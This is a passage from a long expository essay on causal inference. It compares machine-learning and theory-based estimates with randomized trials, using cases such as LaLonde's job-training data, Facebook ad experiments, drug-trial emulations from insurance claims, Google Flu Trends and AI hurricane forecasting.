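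In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion. From LaLonde's data on men, they kept the 185 trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings were on record. They then used propensity scores to discard men from the surveys who were unlike the trainees, and their estimates came close to the trial's.

Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten estimators, including linear regression, matching, double machine learning and a doubly robust method based on random forests. They analysed both the full survey groups and trimmed versions. For the trimmed versions, they dropped people whose characteristics appeared almost only in the trial or almost only in the survey, then paired each remaining trainee with the most similar man in the survey.

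| Survey group | Trial's answer | Difference before adjustment | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial |
| The same, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Close together, centred near the trial |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| The same, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

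In the first survey, trimming moved the unadjusted difference by almost $10,000, to within about $430 of the trial's estimate. After trimming, the choice between a forest and a linear model made little difference. Trimming is itself a form of adjustment, because it uses the same covariates, but it mainly helps by preventing a method from using the earnings of men with steady jobs to estimate what a trainee would have earned without the training.

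Discarding so many people costs less precision than one might expect. If earnings vary equally in both groups, cutting the survey group from 15,922 men to 185 multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/185 + 1/185}{1/185 + 1/15922}} \approx 1.4.$$

In the comparison with the second survey, trimming removed trainees and changed the trial's own result from $1,794 to $306. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* repeats the comparison with a milder rule that keeps more trainees, for whom the trial's result is $1,775. Three of the four estimators gave about $1,000, with wide intervals, and propensity score matching gave about −$1,300. An analyst's decision about whom to drop can therefore change both the estimate and the trial result used to judge it.

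Even the success with the first survey may be partly luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect on something the treatment cannot have changed. They chose earnings in 1975, before the training began, and left that year's earnings and employment out of the covariates. With the trial's controls, the estimated effect was close to zero, as it should be. With the survey controls, every method estimated a large negative effect, with or without trimming. This failure isn't conclusive, because earnings in 1975 may be the confounder that the main analysis needs to adjust for. But the test doesn't support ignorability, and an analyst without the trial would have had no good reason to believe the estimates.

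Effects for particular kinds of trainee were even harder to recover than the average effect. Estimates from the trial data ranged from −$236 to $3,817, while those from the full survey data ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though their average was about right.

Covariates probably mattered as well. LaLonde's original sample of men has no data on 1974 earnings, and in that sample modern estimators agree with one another after trimming but mostly give negative effects. Restricting the data to men with known 1974 earnings also doubled the trial's estimate, so the two samples aren't cleanly comparable. Still, nearly four decades of better estimators have not made the original sample yield reliable estimates. Where estimates succeeded, they did so mostly because of a suitable comparison group and a longer earnings history, and a more flexible fit helped little. LaLonde's data remain a standard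 test, including for recent estimators trained on simulated data.

### Five thousand features at Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. It had more than 5,000 covariates, compared with the ten available to LaLonde's successors. The median experiment involved 7.3 million users. Many experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, so there were 1,673 comparisons in all.

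Each experiment withheld the ad from a random control group. The researchers set that group aside and compared the remaining targeted users who saw the ad with those who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. In the median experiment, 77% of the targeted users outside the control group saw the ad. An automatic auction had decided which ads to show, based partly on Facebook's prediction of how likely each user was to respond. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more.

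The covariates included age, interests, recent activity, earlier dealings with the advertiser and some of Facebook's predictions. Gordon and colleagues used deep neural networks to estimate propensity scores. They then either compared users with similar scores or applied double machine learning, which added a neural network for the outcome. They measured the effect as lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the share of viewers who act.

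| Median lift | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning differed significantly from the trial in 75% of the comparisons, and matching in 89%.

Small effects make this test hard to pass. Suppose 1.05% of the people who saw an ad bought the product, and 1.00% would have bought it anyway. The true lift is 5%. If apparently similar people who didn't see the ad bought at a rate of 0.85%, because they were already a little less interested, the estimated lift is 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. The hidden difference of 0.15 percentage points makes the estimate almost five times the true lift.

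Adjusting for the covariates made both methods more accurate than the raw comparison of viewers and non-viewers in roughly four fifths of cases. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the outcome. Its median estimates were also lower than those from matching with the same covariates, so better use of the data moved the estimates towards the trial results. But for final steps, although double machine learning overestimated less on average, the typical size of the error was about the same for both methods, at 56 or 57 percentage points of lift.

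Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. The auction used information that changed from moment to moment, and Facebook didn't keep it in a form that anyone could use later to measure an ad's effect. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it by adding the missing information and checking whether the error shrank. They also didn't tune the neural networks separately for each experiment, but found good settings on a random subset and used them for every experiment. This may have added some misspecification bias, though it is unlikely to account for most of an error this large.

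The study refutes the idea that a few thousand covariates are enough for ignorability to hold. An advertiser would usually have had far fewer.

### One Windows feature, two outcomes

A newer comparison from Microsoft makes it easier to tell a poor fit from a missing covariate. In December 2022 the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of the devices in an experiment. Owners of a separate set of devices could switch it on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* compares the two groups on a general measure of performance and the measure the feature was meant to change. The company masked the details so it could release the data.

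For the general measure, after careful tuning and trimming, all five estimators, including plain linear regression, had intervals that contained the trial's result. Trimming removed 32% of the devices because almost no one similar to their owners had chosen the feature. Without trimming, only the doubly robust estimator's interval contained the trial's result. With trimming but badly tuned models, the doubly robust estimate could be as biased as the raw difference between the groups.

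No method recovered the effect on the targeted measure. The trial showed a 43% fall in the probability of the outcome, while the best estimates from the volunteers showed a 54% fall, barely different from the raw comparison. The devices, covariates and methods were the same as before. Among devices with the feature, the covariates hardly predicted this outcome. Given one device with the outcome and one without, the model identified the one with the outcome only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

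The researchers suspect, probably correctly, that a missing confounder affects only the targeted measure. But the volunteers had also chosen the feature, some of them perhaps months earlier, while the experiment switched it on for people who hadn't asked for it. If the feature works differently for people who want it, part of the gap exists because the volunteer data and the trial measured different effects. The estimates from the volunteers did rank groups of devices in the same order as the trial, so Microsoft could have used them to learn where the feature had the largest effect, though not how large the effect was.

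### Surgery or drugs for acid reflux

The REFLUX study in Britain compared keyhole surgery and drugs as treatments for chronic acid reflux. Of its 810 patients, 357 accepted random assignment. The other 453 preferred to choose their treatment, and 261 of them chose surgery. Both parts of the study used the same 21 hospitals, entry rules and questionnaires, so researchers could try to recover the trial's result from the patients who chose their own treatment.

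Patients who chose surgery were sicker, averaging 49 on a heartburn scale where higher is better, against 74 for those who chose drugs. Keele and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, weight, work, education, hospital, general health and five symptom scales, using 20 combinations of method and software. They scored each combination by adding the squared difference between its estimate and the trial's to the width of its 95% interval. The scores are only a rough guide because the first term is in squared units and the second is not. These are some of the scores for a measure of reflux-specific quality of life.

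| Method | Error score |
|---|---|
| Propensity score matching | 71.0 |
| The same, followed by regression | 8.5 |
| Linear regression | 9.8 |
| Matching with limits on imbalance | 10.1 |
| Generalised random forests | 11.4 |
| BART | 17.0 |
| Super Learner with TMLE | 37.3 |

Super Learner with TMLE gave results that differed significantly from the trial's, and adding more learners to its library didn't help. Propensity score matching did badly because it left the groups visibly different on important covariates. The version of matching that did well limits those differences in advance, which is the same idea as the constraints experts use to guide a match. Regression's score also depended on the software, at 9.8 in R and 43.2 in Stata, perhaps because Stata's command fits a separate regression for each treatment group.

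On general health, the other outcome, all three machine learning methods were statistically indistinguishable from the trial. So were most of the simpler ones.

Every method had the same patients and covariates, so the differences in their scores come from how each method fits the data. Removing the imbalance mattered a lot, but flexibility itself brought no clear benefit. Propensity score matching does not always perform so poorly. *Using public clinical trial reports to probe non-experimental causal inference methods* tested three methods on insurance claims and found matching particularly good at detecting large effects that trials had already established.

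The ranking in the table deserves less trust than the design suggests, because many patients didn't get the treatment they were assigned or had chosen. Keele and colleagues compared patients according to the original assignment or choice in both parts of the study. But 67 of the 178 patients assigned to surgery had drugs instead, compared with 43 of the 261 who chose surgery. A few patients also switched the other way, so being in the surgery group raised the chance of an operation by 57 percentage points in the trial and 80 points among those who chose. If surgery helps everyone equally, the effect among those who chose should be about 40% larger than the trial's, and a method that reproduced the trial's result exactly from their data would be wrong.

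### Drug trials rebuilt from insurance claims

Many bad observational estimates come from comparing the wrong people over the wrong period, and no outcome model can fix that. Target trial emulation tries to prevent this mistake. Researchers write the protocol of a trial, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts, then imitate it as closely as they can using existing records.

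The IDEAL trial found that starting dialysis early rather than late made little difference to kidney patients' survival. A Swedish study that imitated the trial using registry data found hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97. A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups, and 1 means no difference. Conventional analyses of the same question instead favoured starting late. One reason such analyses go wrong is that patients must survive long enough to start dialysis late, so earlier deaths are never counted against waiting.

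RCT-DUPLICATE applied this approach on a large scale, attempting to emulate 32 drug trials, two of them still running, with American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The team used conventional propensity score matching and put most of its effort into the design. According to *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, a summary of the first ten emulations, it helped to compare a drug with another drug for the same condition instead of with no treatment. People who take either drug have at least seen a doctor about the same problem.

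Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the trial and claims results was 0.82. Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* reports that it was 0.93 in the 16 pairs where the claims allowed a close imitation of the trial and 0.53 in the other 16. The team chose how to divide the pairs after seeing the results. A high correlation also doesn't mean the results agree, since emulations that all exaggerated the effects by the same factor could still be perfectly correlated with the trials.

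Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 29 of the pairs. They measured how much the pairs differed on a scale where 1 means no more than chance would produce. The pairs scored 1.90, although the differences averaged almost exactly zero. Allowing for three features of the trials brought the score down to 1.00:

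- Some trials began treatment in hospital, which claims data don't show.
- Some made patients stop an earlier drug on entering, so the trial measured the effect of stopping one drug as well as starting another.
- Some tested slow-acting drugs, which patients in ordinary care often give up before the benefit appears.

These are differences in the questions the studies asked, and a more flexible fit would not have removed any of them. But Heyard and colleagues chose the three features after trying all 1,024 combinations of ten candidates, which is a lot of searching for a dataset of 29 pairs.

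A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), partly supports their explanation. It collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, mostly of drugs. The correlation between paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely imitated the trial. Agreement was again worse for slow-acting treatments, but stopping an earlier drug, the strongest single factor in Heyard and colleagues' analysis, made no difference. The best model explained only about 10% of the variation between pairs, though some of the rest must be due to chance.

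The 106 emulations neither overestimated nor underestimated effects by much on average, but a small average difference can hide large differences for individual drugs, and these matter to the patients who take them. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 earlier reviews and also found little difference on average between observational studies and trials, yet 43% of the comparisons met its definition of an extreme difference.

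Hindsight is another problem. As Wang and colleagues point out, the emulations in their review came after the trials had published their results, so teams could have kept working until they got the known answer, or left a failure unpublished. They cite a study by Lars Hemkens and colleagues of 16 observational studies that appeared before the corresponding trials. Those 16 studies exaggerated the effect on deaths by about 31%. They weren't designed as emulations, so better design may explain some of the later improvement. Including two unfinished trials in RCT-DUPLICATE was a sensible precaution, and it would be good to include many more.

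Among these tests, the emulations give the strongest evidence that study design brings estimates closer to trial results, but they give little evidence about the effect of how models are fitted. Wang and colleagues found good agreement for both matching and doubly robust methods, but the methods were not randomly assigned to studies, and only 12 of the 106 pairs used doubly robust methods.

### Letting an algorithm choose the covariates

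Claims data contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. Few record a confounder directly, but many are rough signs of one. An order for a wheelchair, for example, suggests frailty, which claims don't measure. In 2009, *High-dimensional Propensity Score Adjustment in Studies of Treatment Effects Using Health Care Claims Data*, by Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues, presented an algorithm for finding such signs. Schneeweiss later helped to lead RCT-DUPLICATE.

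1. The investigators divide the records from before treatment into separate lists, such as hospital diagnoses and prescriptions.
2. The algorithm finds the most common codes in each list.
3. It turns each code into yes-or-no covariates for whether a patient had it at least once, fairly often or very often.
4. It ranks these covariates by how much confounding each could cause.
5. It adds the top few hundred, often 500, to the covariates the investigators have already chosen, and estimates a propensity score from all of them.

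The ranking uses a formula by the statistician Irwin Bross. If $p_1$ of the treated patients and $p_0$ of the untreated ones have a code, and patients with the code are $r$ times as likely to have the outcome, then ignoring the code multiplies the estimated risk ratio by

$$\frac{p_1(r-1)+1}{p_0(r-1)+1}.$$

If 30% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones have a code that doubles the risk, the result is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18. Ignoring that code would make the treatment look 18% more harmful than it is. The algorithm ranks the covariates with results furthest from 1 first.

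People still make many of the decisions. Tazare, Wyss and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency of high-dimensional propensity score analyses*, call the procedure semi-automated because investigators have to choose the lists, the ranking rule and the number of covariates. They complain that published studies report these choices inconsistently. *Do Orally Disintegrating Tablets Facilitate Medical Adherence and Clinical Outcomes*, a Japanese study of stroke patients who had trouble swallowing, used ten lists, four of them from dental records. The investigators' own covariates also stay in the model whatever their rank, a safeguard that *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* (2025) stresses.

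Schneeweiss and colleagues tested the algorithm on a question that trials had already answered. Newer painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors cause fewer serious stomach complications than older ones, but doctors tended to give them to patients whose stomachs were already at risk. Among 49,653 older Americans, the unadjusted risk ratio was 1.09, so the newer drugs looked slightly worse. Adjusting for 15 covariates chosen by the investigators lowered it to 0.94, and adding 500 chosen by the algorithm lowered it to 0.88.

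Better covariates moved this estimate towards the trials, and most of the movement came from the 15 that people had picked. Adding those 15 first may exaggerate their share, since the 500 codes contain much of the same information and might have done nearly as well alone. The final interval ran from 0.73 to 1.06, so even the full adjustment didn't establish a benefit. The researchers also knew which direction was right, and a shift in that direction is weaker evidence than matching a specific value.

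Later versions drop the ranking. In *Evaluating Large-Scale Propensity Score Performance Through Real-World and Synthetic Data Experiments* (2018), Yuxi Tian, Martijn Schuemie and Marc Suchard gave all the recorded covariates at once to a form of LASSO, which kept those that helped to predict treatment. This balanced the groups better than the 2009 algorithm. It also did better on negative controls, which here were outcomes that neither of the drugs being compared should affect. Results were mixed in simulations with a known effect. A study can include dozens of negative controls, even when no suitable trial exists, but they can't show whether a method recovers a real effect.

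Automatic selection may also pick up instruments and colliders, which can increase bias. A method that selects whatever predicts treatment will select instruments. Bross's formula gives some protection against instruments, because a covariate unrelated to the outcome has $r = 1$ and a result of exactly 1, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. But if the treatment has an effect, an instrument will be associated with the outcome through the treatment, so its $r$ won't be exactly 1. The formula doesn't protect against colliders, because they look just like confounders in the data.

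Adjusting for an instrument probably does little harm in most studies. In the simulations Jessica Myers and colleagues reported in *Effects of Adjusting for Instrumental Variables on Bias and Precision of Effect Estimates* (2011), it could increase bias, but in most scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. They advised researchers to worry more about missing confounders, which agrees with Ding and Miratrix's advice about colliders. An investigator who knows that one region's insurer refused to pay for the newer drug can still leave region out of the adjustment, if she thinks to look for it among several hundred codes.

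## Whether theory holds up better than a fit in new settings

Even an estimate that matches a randomised trial describes only the people and conditions behind the data, and its users usually want to apply it to other people or later conditions. Theory should have its biggest advantage here. A fitted model summarises how variables moved together in the past, while a theory of the mechanism includes a claim about which of those relationships will stay the same when conditions change. Researchers can use the theory to work out the consequences of the change, but this is an advantage only if the claim is true.

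### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the classic statement of the argument in 1976, when he criticised the way governments used statistical models to choose economic policies. He argued that people act partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the model's equations summarise.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that the unemployment rate, in per cent, is really

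$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. If inflation has varied around 2% for decades and everybody expects 2%, the records will follow the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$. Linear regression or a random forest would find this line, and it would predict well in held-out years. A government relying on it would expect 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. That might work for a year or so, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment goes back to 5% and the inflation remains.

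Held-out years can't reveal the problem, because no government tried the policy in them. Cox made the same point to Breiman about cutting X-rays.

The models Lucas attacked were sets of equations written by economists, though, not black boxes. The economists had been wrong about which equations would stay the same when policy changed. Keynesian economists questioned how much of the joint rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s the critique could explain. Its logic is sound, but how far behaviour shifts after a given policy change is an empirical question.

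### Carrying an effect to another population

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use the term transportability for a related problem, which is when researchers can work out an effect in one population from a study of another. Suppose a trial in the invented hospital finds that a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 mild cases and none among severe cases. With 60% mild cases, it prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients overall. A second hospital records only 20% of its patients as mild. If the drug works equally well within each grade of severity in both places, the effect there is

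$$\sum_s \text{effect}(s)\,P^*(s) = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2$$

deaths prevented per 100 patients, where $P^*(s)$ is the share of patients with severity $s$ in the second hospital.

But perhaps the second hospital's patients are no sicker, and its doctors label two thirds of the mild cases severe. The drug would then still prevent 6 deaths per 100 patients, but reweighting would give an estimate one third that size. The severity column looks the same in both situations, so neither a bigger trial at the first hospital nor a better algorithm would help. Someone has to know why the two hospitals' records differ, and asking the doctors may be enough to find out, without any further theory.

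### Theories of risk against black boxes

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether theories hold up better than black boxes in new settings. The test used experiments in which people named the sum of money they found exactly as attractive as a lottery. For example, someone might say that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to her. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of subjects, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group.

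They tested two theories. Expected utility theory, in the version they used, has one adjustable number, which measures how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to give too much or too little weight to probabilities. It values a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise at

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + \{1 - w(p)\}\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma},$$

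where $v(z) = z^\alpha$ for gains, and losses have their own exponent. The data determine four numbers, while the theory fixes the rest. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on similar lotteries.

When the researchers trained and tested each method within the same group, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but by small margins. Prospect theory's errors were 6% larger than the forest's on average, and expected utility's were 21% larger.

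They then trained each method on one group and used it to predict the answers of another. They divided each error by the smallest error any method achieved when trained on the second group itself, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often predicted well, but its worst predictions were far less accurate than prospect theory's.

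The forest did worse than the theories mainly when the lotteries changed. Andrews and colleagues checked whether it had also learned quirks of the people it was trained on, using 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had valued the same 27 lotteries. All the methods, including the forest, had practically the same error in predicting a new group.

In an extreme case from the paper, the only training example is a person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The task is to predict the value of a ticket that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise. Expected utility theory fitted to that answer predicts a little under $11. A decision tree fitted to the same answer predicts $3, even though the ticket always pays at least $10.

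Some of the gap between the methods comes from three of the 44 groups, in which the odds varied but the prizes never did. Under a simple rule that the researchers fitted to the results, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these three groups, and 1.4 times otherwise. The three groups supplied the training data in 129 of the 1,892 pairings, or 7%, enough to account for much of the top of the forest's range. Training on three groups at a time instead of one also narrowed the gap.

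Theory therefore helped where the training data didn't cover part of the range. The nearest equivalent in a causal study is poor overlap, as when all patients of some kind get the drug and an analyst has to guess how they would do without it. The experiment doesn't show that theories estimate treatment effects better, since the methods only predicted what people would say about lotteries. It also used some of the most thoroughly tested theories in economics, and a newer or worse theory might not have done as well.

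### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from people's searches, is a well-known example of a fit that stopped working. Its designers looked through about 50 million search terms for those that best tracked official figures on visits to doctors. With so many candidates, some terms matched only because they also peaked in winter, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the designers had to remove by hand.

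The system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice as many flu-related visits as the official figures showed. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They suspected that one reason was Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed. This is close to Lucas's point, because a change to the search engine changed the behaviour that produced the data.

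The failure of Google's flu estimates is weaker evidence for theory than people often assume. Projecting forward from official figures a few weeks old was more accurate, and it uses no theory of how flu spreads. Combining those figures with Google's estimates was more accurate still.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the case for theory. Neural networks trained on past weather now predict hurricane paths better than physics-based models do, even though physicists have long known the equations that govern the atmosphere and weather agencies have spent decades solving them on supercomputers.

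Through 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It was the second season in a row that the model had been more accurate at most time ranges. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and its predictions changed more from one run to the next, which is a drawback for anyone planning an evacuation.

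*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's cyclone model and its results on storms from 2023 to 2025. The model's five-day track forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The model also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised American physics model with a much finer grid.

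### Storms stronger than any in the training data

These successes don't show whether a learned model can forecast a storm unlike any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on different versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015, one of which left out every moment when the tropics contained a storm of roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

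The model trained without strong storms badly underestimated their intensity. Central pressure falls as a storm strengthens, and in the strong storms it fell below 970 hectopascals, but the model's forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Removing a random quarter of the data while keeping the strong storms did not cause these errors.

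The model still forecast storm tracks well and scored well on weather worldwide, so the usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed the failure. A held-out test can miss such a failure because strong storms are too rare to affect the average score.

The model did much better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. With Pacific storms still in the training data, it could forecast some of the strengthening of Atlantic ones. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures didn't help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. The model's success depended on whether the training data included strong storms with the same mechanism, wherever they occurred.

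Sun and colleagues tested only one model, an early one, though they expect others to have the same weakness. The newer DeepMind results don't contradict their finding, because DeepMind's model was trained on records of nearly 5,000 storms, including very strong ones.

### Record-breaking heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that AI models underestimated how often heat records would fall and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such comparisons involve two different kinds of forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tomorrow will reach a record 42°C and a 90% chance that it will reach only 32°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 33°C, and never the record.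 A single run of a physics model will sometimes show 42°C, even if it uses no better information.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared sets of forecasts with each other, using land temperatures in 2022. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the set.

| | Gain over the physics ensemble in forecasting records, 3 days ahead | Records missed |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | | 39–45% |
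| Physics ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

This is good evidence that AI models can forecast local records. A record was any temperature above the highest from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day, so the training data may well have included similar heat elsewhere. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that FourCastNet could learn from storms in another ocean.

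Learned models can also pick up physical regularities that nobody built into them. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics ensemble did. It underestimated the strongest winds, but in its forecasts winds rose as pressure fell in nearly the same way as in the reference data (a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88), even though its training had scored each variable and each place separately.

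### Why weather suits a flexible fit

Lucas's objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting, because the laws governing the atmosphere stay the same from year to year and a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. The training data cover decades of weather across the whole globe. Developers also find out within days whether each forecast was right, whereas a hospital that misjudges a drug's effect may never find out.

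Theory also enters through the data, so a network with no physics in its equations can still depend heavily on physicists' work. FourCastNet learned from a reconstruction of past weather that comes from a physics model, with relatively small adjustments to fit observations. DeepMind's cyclone model starts every forecast from a similar analysis by the European weather centre.

A hurricane model predicts where a storm will go, which anyone can later check, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town also needs to know how many lives an evacuation would save. Officials evacuate the towns they expect the storm to hit hardest, so evacuated towns may have more deaths than others even if every evacuation saves lives. A network could predict those deaths very accurately and still wrongly suggest that evacuation causes them.

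The distinction between forecasting and intervention is less sharp within the atmosphere. Sun and colleagues cite work by Hakim and Masanam in which AI weather models predicted the response to small local disturbances quite unlike anything in their training data, a task close to predicting the effect of an intervention. This probably works because the inputs describe the atmosphere in such detail that a hidden confounder is unlikely, whereas medical records describe patients much less completely.

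### Building known mechanisms into flexible models

Researchers can combine equations with a flexible fit. In *AI for Science*, Berens, Cranmer and colleagues (2023) describe models of how landscapes respond to a changing climate, in which known equations govern evaporation and machine learning fills in the less understood biology. Modelers hope the equations will still hold in conditions outside the historical range. A purely mechanistic model can also fail in those conditions, because plants open and close their pores differently in extreme heat. Berens and colleagues expect such hybrids to be more reliable, but they give no results from a direct comparison.

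In weather forecasting, there is some evidence for simple combinations. The statistical correction in the table made the physics ensemble much better at forecasting records, though both AI models still beat it on the overall score. Averaging physics and AI forecasts also helps, because their errors partly cancel out. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is smaller by a factor of

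$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0.87 when $\rho$ is 0.5. Alet and colleagues added DeepMind's model to the averages of physics-based and other models that American forecasters already used, giving it extra weight. Track errors fell by 28% on average and errors in wind speed by 6%. For wind speed several days ahead, the existing average was better than DeepMind's model alone, so the physics models were still contributing something.

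The evidence for forcing a network to obey a physical law is weaker. In real tropical storms, pressure and wind are in a particular balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre by about as much whether or not the training data included strong storms, yet the version trained with strong storms forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that enforcing the balance might not have fixed the other version's failure, because the main problem was the lack of strong storms in its training data. They also warn against assuming, without testing, that hybrid weather models extrapolate better.

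They think using theory to supply the missing examples is more promising. A physics model could generate storms stronger than any on record, which developers could add to the training data. However, it is difficult to place a simulated storm in realistic global weather without teaching the network something physically impossible.

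## Estimators trained on simulated data, and language models as analysts

Real data show at most one potential outcome for each patient, but a simulation can generate both, so the true effect is known. A neural network trained on enough simulated datasets might learn to estimate effects without anyone designing a method for it. Another way to replace part of the expert's work is to ask a language model, trained on much of the published literature, for the subject knowledge.

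### Learning the estimator

Statisticians took about two decades to get from propensity score weighting to doubly robust formulas. In *Black Box Causal Inference*, Bynum, Puli and colleagues (2025) propose finding estimators by training a neural network instead of deriving them by hand.

1. The analyst chooses a family of causal models, such as all those in which one recorded confounder affects both treatment and outcome in a straight line.
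2. The computer draws a model from the family at random and generates a dataset from it.
3. It runs the same model with everyone treated and with no one treated, which gives the true average effect.
4. The network predicts the effect from the dataset alone, and training adjusts the network to reduce its squared error.
5. After thousands of rounds, the analyst feeds in the real dataset and takes the network's prediction as the estimate.

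Training took between a few minutes and 17 hours, depending on the problem. After that, each new estimate is almost immediate.

The causal assumptions all enter at the first step, and nothing later can check them. Bynum and colleagues make this precise by splitting the training error into four parts. Let $\theta$ be the true effect in a simulated world, $\tilde\theta$ the computer's approximation to it, $D_n$ a dataset of $n$ people, $D_\infty$ an unlimited one, and $f$ the network. Then

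$$E[(\tilde\theta - f(D_n))^2] = \underbrace{E[(\tilde\theta-\theta)^2]}_{\text{simulation}} + \underbrace{E[(f(D_n) - E[\theta\mid D_n])^2]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{E[(E[\theta\mid D_\infty]-E[\theta\mid D_n])^2]}_{\text{sample size}} + \underbrace{E[(\theta - E[\theta\mid D_\infty])^2]}_{\text{identification}}.$$

Simulating more people shrinks the simulation error, a better network shrinks the training error, and bigger datasets shrink the sample-size error. The identification error is the error left when the network makes the best possible prediction from unlimited data.

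The two invented hospitals had identical records, but the drug prevented 5 deaths per 100 patients in one and caused 12.5 in the other. If the simulated family contains both kinds of hospital in equal numbers, the best prediction from such records is the average, 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 12.5 = 3.75 extra deaths per 100 patients. That is wrong by 8.75 deaths in either hospital, however many patients there are. Whoever writes the simulator chooses the mix of hospitals, and that choice can change the sign of the prediction. If nine tenths of the simulated hospitals were of the first kind, the best prediction would be −3.25, and the drug would appear to save lives.

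The formula averages over the simulated family, so a family containing only the first kind of hospital would have no identification error. The network would still predict −5 for the second hospital, an error of 17.5 deaths per 100 that the formula does not include.

### Instruments and job training

Researchers can use an instrument $Z$ to estimate an effect even when a confounder is missing from the data. If the relationships are linear, the effect of treatment $A$ on outcome $Y$ is $\text{Cov}(Z,Y)/\text{Cov}(Z,A)$. A weak instrument barely changes the treatment, so the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can be enormous. The standard method, two-stage least squares, has this problem. Bynum and colleagues compared it with their network on simulated data from the same family as the network's training data.

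| Typical error with an instrument | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Black Box Causal Inference | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Two-stage least squares, with a neural network | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two-stage least squares, linear | 43.7 | 1.03 |

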